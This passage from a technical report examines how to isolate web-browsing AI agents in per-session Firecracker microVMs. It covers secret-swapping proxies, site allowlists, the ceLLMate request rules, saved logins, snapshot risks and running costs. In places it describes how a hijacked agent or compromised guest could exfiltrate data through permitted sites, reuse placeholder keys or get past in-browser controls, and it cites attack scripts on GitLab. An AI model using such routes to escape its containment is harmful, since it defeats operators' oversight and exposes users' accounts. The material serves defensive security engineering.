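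Secrets stay on the host. Instead of a GitHub key, for example, the guest gets a placeholder, a random string that is useless elsewhere. The operator ties the real key to named sites and to one header, a labelled line in a web request. When a request to one of those sites has the placeholder in that header, the proxy swaps in the key. It blocks the placeholder anywhere else in the traffic it reads, and removes the key from replies in case the site repeats it.

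All 13 end-to-end checks passed on real hardware, including checks that the guest had no network card, that the proxy refused the metadata address, and that it swapped the secret only in the right header. Fifteen fuzzers found nine flaws, six of them in the proxy. The worst could have sent the real key to another website while the log recorded the permitted one. All nine are fixed, but a proxy that handles secrets and reads hostile input is still a target. Unikraft, which sells microVM hosting, runs its equivalent proxy in a separate microVM so that a flaw in it would not directly expose the host.

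An attacker who takes over the whole guest still can't steal the real key, because the guest only ever held a placeholder. But while the session lasts, the attacker can send their own requests to GitHub with the placeholder, and the proxy will add the real key. What those requests can do still depends on the key's permissions.

The method also suits programs that use keys better than it suits browsers. A website issues new cookies during a visit, and the browser must store and return them, so a proxy would have to intercept and replace every one. None of the 13 checks ran a browser. The proxy refuses connections that encrypt the site's name, which may affect Chromium-based tools, according to the paper. No one has yet tested the system by telling a capable agent to escape from it. This first version also runs Firecracker without its jailer.

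### Why site lists suit narrow tasks

A list of permitted sites works well for an agent with a fixed job. Vardanyan gives the example of an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce, and says it should be able to reach only Salesforce and the system that holds the records. This leaves few pages that could carry an exploit and few places to send stolen data. AWS explains how to enforce such a list with a network firewall outside the session, which reads the site's name at the start of each encrypted connection. It presents this as only a first layer of defence.

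If a user asks an agent to find the best price for a bicycle, nobody can list the allowed sites in advance. Asking a person to approve each unlisted site does not work either. Tracekit Box allows 16 requests to wait for approval at once, and a popular website often loads content from more third parties than that. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) warns that frequent alerts teach people to click through them. A more basic problem with open browsing is that the session could already reach the site that delivered the exploit, so the attacker can send the stolen data back to that site.

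OpenAI's alternative is to check the exact address instead of the site. The agent may automatically load any address that an independent crawler has already found on the public web. If an attacker gets the model to open an address containing the user's email, the crawler will not have seen that address, so the agent has to try something else or ask the user. This check helps when the model has been misled but the browser is not compromised. To restrict a compromised browser, a proxy outside it would have to apply the rule to every request. That would break search results, shopping baskets and most pages behind a login, because their addresses are rarely public.

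A list of permitted sites made for each task is a compromise. According to SecurityWeek, Chrome's agent checks whether each new site is relevant to the task and separates sites it may act on from those it may only read. A server operator could pass a list made this way to a proxy outside the guest. Even with a short list, if strangers can post on a permitted site, an attacker can leave the data there and collect it later. Tracekit Box has the same limitation because it controls which sites a guest may contact but not what the guest sends them.

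### Rules on the browser's requests: ceLLMate

ceLLMate does examine what the browser sends. A rule about clicks is hard to write, because a click at the same point on the screen may open an email or delete it. But almost anything an agent does on a website ends in a web request, and the request shows whether it is an order, a comment or a deletion. ceLLMate asks each website to publish an "agent sitemap", which lists these requests and their meanings, along with a set of ready-made rules. One rule might let the agent place an Amazon order of up to $50.

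Before the task starts, a language model picks the rules the task needs. It sees only the user's request and the rule descriptions, so no web page can influence it. The user confirms the choice, and ceLLMate blocks everything else. On 209 tasks, three models picked exactly the right rules at least 94% of the time in every category of website. They did less well at filling in details such as a price limit, getting 81% to 97% of the retail tasks fully correct.

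Meng and colleagues tested the blocking on the assumption that an attacker had complete control of the agent. They wrote 12 scripts to steal access tokens, delete projects or add the attacker's login key on GitLab, a site for managing software code. The rules allowed only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. Each attack needed a forbidden action, though, and the rules would not have stopped an attacker from posting something harmful in a permitted comment. A sequence of page visits that took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate took between 7.25% and 15% longer with it, depending on the size of the sitemap.

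The scripts took over the agent but not the browser. ceLLMate runs as a Chrome extension and depends on Chrome not being compromised, so an attacker with root in the guest can remove it or send requests from another program. It may be more effective if the attacker controls only a renderer process, because extensions check requests outside the page's process. But some rules use values that ceLLMate reads from the page, such as the total in a shopping basket, which a compromised renderer could falsify.

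AWS's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026) describes another control inside the browser, which can restrict sites, downloads and saved passwords through more than 450 settings. The table compares these controls under the two kinds of takeover. Its entries are inferred from where each control runs, because nobody has tested the controls against a browser exploit.

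| Control | Where it runs | Attacker controls one renderer | Attacker controls the guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Verifiable Action Card* | Browser | Form details may be false | Fails |
| Chrome enterprise policies | Browser | Site rules probably hold | Fails |
| ceLLMate | Browser extension | Most request rules probably hold, but values from the page may be false | Fails |
| AWS's network firewall | Network outside the guest | Holds | Holds, but checks only the site's name |
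| Tracekit Box's proxy | Host | Holds | Holds for destinations and secrets, but not for what permitted sites receive |

An operator could move ceLLMate's rules to a proxy outside the guest. The paper notes that network-level blocking is authoritative but usually coarse, because an ordinary firewall cannot read the contents of encrypted requests. A proxy can read them if the operator gives the guest's browser a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic, as Tracekit Box does for sites with a secret. The proxy could then enforce detailed rules even after an attacker takes over the guest. However, it would have access to every password and private page, and some programs would reject its certificate. It would also have to work out the basket total from the website's replies, because it could not trust the browser's version.

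### Saved logins

Starting every session empty means logging in every time, which is slow, and some sites ask for a code from the user's phone. AWS therefore lets customers save a browser profile and load it into later sessions. This cuts setup from minutes to tens of seconds, according to AWS News' *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now supports browser profiles* (2026). AWS's *CreateBrowserProfile* lists what a profile holds: cookies, browsing history, and data that websites' scripts store in the browser.

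An attacker who exploits the browser gets every login in the session's saved profile, including those for sites the task never visits. Several sessions can use one profile at the same time, and an exploit in any of them exposes the same accounts. Using a separate profile for each user and each site limits how many accounts an exploit exposes.

If the operator saves a profile after an exploit, it can also carry the attacker's changes into the next virtual machine. The attacker might replace the user's login to a file-storage site with a login to their own account, so that later sessions upload the user's documents to the attacker. Some websites run code from their stored data without checking it, so a script planted there could run again in every new session. Programs that the attacker installed in the guest should disappear with the machine, because AWS's list of what a profile saves includes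 only browser data.

AWS's *Using browser profiles* explains that the service saves a profile only when the customer asks it to, and that each save overwrites the last. The safest routine is to log in during a clean session that opens only the site concerned, save the profile, and load it read-only for every task. Sessions that have visited the open web should never save to it. Some sites regularly replace their login cookies, however, and discarding the replacements makes the saved cookies stop working sooner, so somebody will have to log in again from time to time.

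Other storage that outlives the virtual machine needs the same care. Browser Use's newer design gives each session a private one-gigabyte folder that survives restarts, and deletes it after 14 idle days or when the company updates the software. No other session can read it. But if an attacker changes a file there, the change remains when that user's session resumes in a clean virtual machine.

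## What per-session virtual machines cost to run

The virtual machine adds little to the cost of a browser session. Firecracker uses a few megabytes of memory and starts in a fraction of a second, while the browser inside needs gigabytes and often takes longer to start than the virtual machine. Operators spend more on memory that guests hold but no longer use, on spare servers for sudden demand, and on engineers. Most published figures on browsers come from companies that sell hosted browsers or the software they run on.

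### Monitor, guest and browser

Agache and colleagues give design figures for Firecracker of under 5 MB of memory overhead per machine, under 125 milliseconds to start, and up to 150 new machines a second on one host. These figures leave out most of the memory and time a browser session needs, though they are often quoted as what a microVM requires. Browserbase explains that the 5 MB covers only the monitor's own bookkeeping, not the memory the guest's programs use, and that the start time is measured only until the guest's first program runs. The start time also assumes a minimal guest kernel. Unikraft, which sells a competing platform, says an ordinary Linux guest on Firecracker needs 330 milliseconds or more to reach the same point.

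Browserbase puts a container at about 50 milliseconds and 5 MB, and a conventional virtual machine at over five seconds and 300 MB. So Firecracker's own overhead is close to a container's. But the guest can be any size. Unikraft's chief executive notes that a 10 GB Ubuntu image started under Firecracker counts as a microVM, because "micro" describes the monitor (Huici, *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*).

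In Browser Use's hosted service, restoring a saved virtual machine takes under 400 milliseconds and starting Chromium inside it takes a median of 545, according to the company's *How We Made Cloud Browsers Faster*. Customers wait a median of 825 milliseconds for a usable browser, and 99% get one within 1.35 seconds. The company measured this in a test of 10,000 sessions, all of which started.

The available memory figures are allowances, not measurements of Chromium alone. In a pricing example in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing*, a browser session uses 4 to 5 GB. The browser-hosting company Kernel runs Chromium with a visible window in 8 GB instances, according to Unikraft's *Scaling Browser Infrastructure with Snapshot-Based Virtualization* (2026). Firecracker's 5 MB overhead is about 0.1% of a 4 GB session.

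### Memory that guests keep

A host can reuse memory that a program in a container frees, but it often can't reuse memory freed inside a virtual machine because it has no record of which guest memory is free. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, describe this problem on the platform where the AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. They also found that the host and each guest may cache the same file, so memory holds several copies of it. The guests usually have more memory than they need, so they aren't forced to clear old data. *Tide* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents in microVMs, where the host memory behind a guest rises to the guest's peak use and stays there after use falls.

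For a browser, this means one heavy page early in a task can raise the cost of the whole session. AWS's browser service also charges each second for the highest memory use so far. Opening a very large page in its own short session may therefore make the task cheaper, and it is also safer if the page is unfamiliar.

DeepSeek reduces guests' memory use in two ways. Guests on the same server read a single cached copy of the base image. Each guest's kernel also evicts cached file data that no program has touched recently and reports the free memory to the host, which cut memory use by 21.2% in tests. To keep track of the shared disk, each guest needs memory equal to 1/64 of the disk's size, or 2 GB for a 128 GB disk, so DeepSeek shares only read-only layers this way. Sharing also weakens isolation slightly. The host must prevent guests from writing to the shared copy, or an attacker with root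 in one guest could alter files that other sessions run.

### Processor time and rented servers

Agents spend most of a session waiting for the model or the network. About 90% of DeepSeek's sandboxes average no more than 5% of the processor capacity they request, so an operator can safely allocate sessions more processors in total than the server has. This becomes a problem when many browsers start at once, because Chromium uses the most processor time at startup.

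Browser Use originally tied each machine's virtual processors to fixed cores at startup. Launching browsers crowded onto the same cores, and some failed. The company now lets Linux move a browser's work between cores during launch and ties it to fixed cores once the browser is ready. It also gives the browser's processor threads priority over other work. Before the priority change, a test with 1,000 browsers lost 17% of its sessions shortly after they started. Afterward, the same test lost none.

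Firecracker needs KVM, so an operator has to rent either whole physical servers or cloud machines that allow nested virtualisation. Oracle tested the same microVM on both. The physical server was about 3% faster at calculation, 8% to 11% faster at moving data in memory and 16% faster at writing files in sequence. Oracle calls these results illustrative, and running a single microVM on an otherwise idle server is less demanding than running many at once.

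Starting a browser takes much more work on a nested machine. After a restore, the host supplies each piece of the guest's memory when a program first touches it, and on a nested machine that request may pass through two layers of virtualisation. In Browser Use's early version, a restored machine made about 100,000 such requests and took 9.8 seconds to produce a usable browser. The company switched from 4 KB pieces to 2 MB pieces and, before starting the guest, loaded the memory that Chromium needs first. These changes cut the requests to about 1,100 and the wait to 3.1 seconds. The guest had spent another half second searching for an old type of keyboard that did not exist.

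Browser Use accepted this work because ordinary cloud servers are cheaper to keep and quicker to get, with a new one serving browsers about 30 seconds after launch. However, this choice brings back the risk that an attacker who escapes a session could use a KVM flaw such as Januscape against the cloud provider.

### Starting from a saved browser

The later an operator takes a snapshot, the more startup work it saves. Browser Use takes it just before Chromium starts, so every session still takes 545 milliseconds to launch its own browser. Kernel starts Chromium once, saves the running machine to disk and resumes a copy for each request. Kernel previously kept a pool of Docker containers running so that customers wouldn't have to wait, and paid for them whether or not anyone used them.

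Browser Use also plans to save a running browser, but calls this complex. Chromium's open devices, timers, graphics and network connections all have to be in a safe state before the virtual machine is paused. Each copy also has to look like a separate browser to websites.

Start times for saved browsers are easy to misread. Unikraft's *Hardware-Level Browser Isolation for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) reports cold starts of about 10 milliseconds at TinyFish, a company that runs web agents for businesses. Chromium takes far longer than that to launch, so the figure probably measures the time to resume a machine with the browser already open. Browser Use's 9.8 seconds also began with a resumed machine. The time until the browser accepts commands is more useful to a buyer, and the time until it has loaded a page is better still.

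Snapshots take up storage, but less than their full size. *Aquifer* (2026) examined snapshots of nine small cloud programs, each with 1.5 GB of memory, and found that on average 82.8% of the memory pages contained only zeros, which the operator doesn't have to store. A machine with Chromium open would probably have fewer empty pages. An operator can also build snapshots in layers, as Brooker (2022) suggests for AWS Lambda. The operator saves the machine after it boots, restores it, starts the next program and stores only what changed. All the browser snapshots can then share one copy of the booted system. If the guest's kernel changes, though, the operator has to rebuild every layer above it.

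The same technique can pause a session while the agent waits for a person. Kernel's customers can leave a browser for up to 72 hours and resume where they stopped, and Kernel pays only for disk space in the meantime. The saved file holds the session's memory, including login cookies and open pages, so it needs the same protection as a saved browser profile. If an attacker had taken over the guest before the pause, resuming the session restores their control.

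### What the copies have in common

Every machine restored from one snapshot starts with identical memory, including the state of any random-number generator. Unless something changes that state, the copies generate the same random numbers. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) lists cryptographic secrets, identifiers meant to be unique, and nonces (numbers a program must use only once) as the values at risk. On a shared browser service, an attacker could open an account, receive a copy of the same machine and try to predict secrets in other customers' sessions.

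The usual remedy is VMGenID, a virtual device that gives the guest a new random 128-bit number after each restore. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* explains that programs in the guest can replace their old random state when this number changes. Linux does this for the kernel's own generator. Chalios (2022), in *#snapsafe*, warned that generators inside other programs, and identifiers those programs had already created, stayed the same after a restore. AWS's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024) adds that even the kernel's update is "slightly racy", so a program may draw a number just before the update. For its Lambda MicroVMs, AWS tells customers to use generators that read from the kernel, and supplies a modified version of the encryption library OpenSSL that works with snapshots.

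If Chromium is already running in the snapshot, the operator has to consider the random state of all its processes. Taking the snapshot before Chromium starts avoids most of that work and gives each browser its own memory layout.

An old snapshot also preserves an old browser. If Chromium was running when the operator saved the machine, updating the program file on disk doesn't patch the restored browser, because the old code is in the saved memory. Every session restored from that snapshot still has the flaws Google has fixed since. After the September release that fixed an exploited V8 flaw and 229 others, a service with a week-old snapshot would have kept starting vulnerable browsers until somebody replaced the snapshot. Similarly, a paused session that resumes after 72 hours may be running a browser whose flaws have since become public. An operator can set a maximum age for snapshots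 and refuse to restore anything older, but this would end some customers' paused sessions.

### DeltaBox and fast rollback

Some agents try several approaches to a task and return to an earlier point when one fails. They need frequent checkpoints of both files and memory, and saving a whole virtual machine each time is slow. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *DeltaBox* that the sandbox product E2B took 1,072 milliseconds to save a checkpoint and 425 to restore one. Another product, CubeSandbox, took 840 and 644. Yet an average step changed only about 12% of the agent process's memory and 0.005% of its files.

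DeltaBox, which runs inside a Firecracker microVM, saves only the changes. For files, it freezes the current writable layer and puts an empty one on top, so a rollback switches back to the earlier layers. For memory, it uses fork, a Linux operation that duplicates a process but copies a piece of memory only when either process changes it. DeltaBox keeps the duplicate frozen and forks it to restore the saved state. A checkpoint takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens while the agent waits for the model. Restoring takes 1.86 milliseconds on average, or 9.29 from a saved file if the frozen process is gone.

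Dong and colleagues measured this on coding tasks. The fast method works only if the process has a single thread and no live child processes when it forks, and Chromium always has many threads and child processes. A browser would have to use the saved files, and would probably take longer than 9.29 milliseconds because it is much larger than a coding agent's process. A rollback also cannot undo what the agent has done on a website, such as placing an order.

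DeltaBox is not a substitute for a new virtual machine after a suspected exploit. It does not checkpoint the guest's kernel, so an attacker who controls that kernel would still control it after a rollback. Its parallel attempts also share one kernel, which is acceptable for one user's task but not for sessions that belong to different users.

### A worked example

Suppose a service receives ten new sessions a second and each lasts ten minutes, so 6,000 are open at once. Each host has 500 GB of memory available for sessions. The number that fit is:

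sessions per host = host memory ÷ (browser memory + guest memory + monitor memory)

This estimate uses 4 GB per microVM for the browser, as in AWS's example, and 0.005 GB for Firecracker. It assumes another 0.25 GB for the guest's kernel and for cached files that containers would have shared. A host then holds 117 microVMs, compared with 125 containers running the same browser. The service needs 52 hosts with microVMs, about 8% more than the 48 it needs with containers.

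The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the microVM example | Hosts needed |
|---|---|
| None | 52 |
| Browser uses 1 GB | 16 |
| Browser uses 8 GB | 100 |
| Guest adds 1 GB instead of 0.25 GB | 61 |
| Firecracker uses ten times as much memory | 52 |
| Sessions last 5 minutes | 26 |
| Sessions last 20 minutes | 103 |

The browser's memory use affects the running cost most, followed by session length. Closing finished sessions promptly can save more than giving up virtual machines would. If guests fail to return memory, an extra 0.75 GB per guest requires nine more hosts.

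These figures assume that memory runs out before processor time. AWS's example works out to an average of 0.72 virtual processors per session, so 117 sessions would use about 84. With 1 GB browsers, a host would have enough memory for 398 sessions, but running them would take about 287 virtual processors, so more than 16 hosts would probably be needed.

To give customers a browser immediately, the service also needs a warm pool, which is a stock of already started browsers. The pool's minimum size is the arrival rate multiplied by the start time. At ten requests a second and Browser Use's median start time of 825 milliseconds, the pool needs nine browsers. With a start time of 9.8 seconds, it would need 98, which would still fit on one host. Faster starts therefore save little money when demand is steady, although customers notice them.

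Sudden demand costs far more. If arrivals double from 10 to 20 a second and a new server takes 30 seconds to start, 300 extra sessions arrive before it is ready, and the operator needs about three spare hosts to take them. If getting a physical server took ten minutes, 6,000 extra sessions would arrive, and the operator would need a second fleet on standby. Uneven traffic also leaves servers idle. A service that needs 6,000 sessions for two hours a day and 600 for the rest uses less than a fifth of its capacity if it always keeps enough servers for the peak.

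DeepSeek's servers have about 1.6 TB of memory each and have run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs per server, which is about 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM. The fourfold difference may not come from virtualization, because DeepSeek gives the two kinds of sandbox different work. Few of either run browsers, so these figures are only a rough guide to density for browser sessions. On one server over a sampled day, the peaks were 1,048 containers and 524 microVMs. Unikraft reports the opposite result for a customer that replaced 25 to 30 Docker containers per server with 90 microVMs. The same program should not need less memory in a virtual machine, so something else probably changed too.

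### What operators use and charge

The figures in this table are the companies' own or their suppliers'.

| Operator | Isolation | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | One Firecracker microVM per browser, on ordinary cloud servers | $0.06 per browser-hour |
| AWS AgentCore Browser | One microVM per session | $0.0895 per virtual processor per hour, plus $0.00945 per GB of memory per hour |
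| TinyFish | One Unikraft microVM per browser, mostly on physical servers | About 200 at once per server |
| Kernel | One virtual machine per browser | Plans from $30 a month |
| DeepSeek | Mostly containers, which run inside larger virtual machines | About 3 million sandboxes a day in a group of 160 servers |

AWS calculates that an example ten-minute session costs $0.0123, or about 7 cents an hour. The session uses two virtual processors while active and 0.4 while waiting, and its memory rises from 4 to 5 GB. But AWS leaves out the processor use during the wait and counts only 4 GB of memory throughout. Including the missing processor use and memory raises the cost to about $0.018, or 11 cents an hour. The bill depends heavily on what pages do in the background while the agent waits for the model.

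Browser Use first ran browser-only agents on AWS Lambda. After it let agents run code, it moved each one into its own Unikraft microVM on physical servers, as Cundric described in February. According to Unikraft's *How Browser Use Built Their Agent Sandbox Infrastructure on Bare Metal* (2026), Browser Use had also tried Vercel's cloud functions, which started too slowly, and Kubernetes and Docker, which didn't isolate agents well enough and were complicated to run. Other companies' hosted browsers became too expensive as its usage grew.

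Browser Use then moved its agents and browsers to separate infrastructure. The agents went to AWS's AgentCore, because demand could jump from almost nothing to thousands of agents and Cundric did not want to pay for idle servers. The browsers went to Firecracker machines that Browser Use manages itself. The company says that Unikraft ran browsers well, but that servers had to be added manually and demand could grow faster than they were added. Unikraft now advertises that it can start new hosts in under 20 seconds.

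In March, Unikraft said that running a browser on its platform cost Browser Use about $0.30 an hour, five times what Browser Use now charges its own customers. The two figures may not cover the same things, since the March machines also ran the agent and its code.

Browserbase recommends Firecracker for untrusted sessions but does not say in its guide what its own browsers run in. DeepSeek is the clearest case of a large operator that chose containers for most of its work. Huang and colleagues cite containers' fast starts and high density. DeepSeek uses microVMs where security matters more, including for agents that operate a computer. It groups its containers inside full virtual machines, so an attacker who escapes a container still faces a hardware boundary. All the sandboxes also belong to DeepSeek, which makes a shared kernel less risky than it would be for a service with many customers.

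### Graphics, debugging and updates

Firecracker has no virtual graphics card, so Chromium has to draw pages on the CPU. This is usually fine for text and forms, but maps, games and video are slower, and some sites treat the missing hardware as a sign of a bot. In Browser Use's own benchmark, plain headless Chromium avoided being blocked 2% of the time, and the same browser with a visible window did so 50% of the time. The company says most of its competitors therefore pay for a display server and graphics hardware. It modified Chromium instead, and reports that its version avoids being blocked 81% of the time without a display.

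Operators who need a graphics card usually have to use another virtual machine monitor. Kernel built its own management system that can use Firecracker, QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor, and runs graphics-accelerated browsers on QEMU, according to ZenML's *Fast Open-Source Infrastructure for AI Agents to Access the Internet*. DeepSeek also sends graphics work to full virtual machines. Each additional virtual device gives an attacker in the guest more code to attack, so an operator might reserve these machines for tasks that need them.

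MicroVMs are less convenient to debug than containers. An engineer can open a command line in a running Docker container with one command, but doing so in a microVM requires a helper program inside the guest and a channel to reach it. If the guest fails before that program starts, the serial console may be the only source of information. Cundric's team runs the same image in Docker on laptops and in microVMs in production, which makes most bugs easy to reproduce. Problems with the virtual machine itself, such as the search for a keyboard or the flood of memory requests, would not appear on the laptop. Logs also have to be copied out of the guest while it runs, because they are lost when it shuts down.

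The operator has to update Chromium, the guest's kernel, Firecracker and the host's kernel separately. Chromium's updates are the most urgent and frequent, because every page can reach the browser. Each Chromium update needs a new image and a new snapshot. A new version of Firecracker protects only machines that start after the update.

Some companies add to this work by maintaining their own version of Chromium. Browserbase does so because changing Chrome's behaviour with scripts did not give it enough control, and Browser Use does so to avoid bot detection. Whenever Google publishes a security fix, their engineers must merge it and rebuild the browser before they can start on the snapshot. Attackers can study the fix during that time, so a customer should ask how many days the provider usually takes.

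DeepSeek stores its microVMs' base images and task files as separate layers and combines them when a machine starts, so a security fix to the base system only requires rebuilding the base. During one week, its microVMs used two shared base images and 53,590 sets of task files. If each set had included its own copy of the base system, one fix would have meant tens of thousands of rebuilds.

### Cheaper ways to get similar protection

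A hosted browser is usually cheapest for a team with few sessions or uneven demand. AWS lists a cloud server with eight virtual processors and 16 GB of memory at $0.289 an hour. It can hold three 4 GB browsers with some memory left for the system, which comes to just under 10 cents per browser-hour if all three are always busy. AWS's hosted browser costs 11 cents an hour, so the team's own server saves money only if it is in use more than about 88% of the time, not counting staff costs. Browser Use charges 6 cents an hour, which is less than the team's own server costs per browser-hour even at full use. A server with more memory per processor would make self-hosting more competitive, and large operators get better prices. A team that uses a hosted browser also has to trust the provider with its users' logins and accept the provider's choices about Chrome's sandbox and updates.

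gVisor costs less for a team that already runs containers on cloud servers without nested virtualisation. The team has no guest kernel or snapshots to maintain, and a session does not hold a fixed block of memory. For a company that runs only its own sessions, the protection is similar enough that these savings will often outweigh the slower system calls.

A dedicated server per customer can also replace microVMs. A rented cloud server is normally a virtual machine already, so running only one customer's sessions on it separates that customer from the others at the cloud provider's boundary. The operator can use ordinary containers inside and avoid the cost of nesting, although that customer's users still share a kernel. This works for a few large customers who keep their servers busy. But 1,000 small customers who each run one ten-minute session an hour would need 1,000 servers, which would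 cost $289 an hour in total, compared with about $18 for AWS's hosted browser.

If users can wait half a minute, the operator can instead start an ordinary small cloud server for each session and delete it afterwards. The delay would hardly affect an overnight research task, and the operator would get a separate kernel for every session without running Firecracker.
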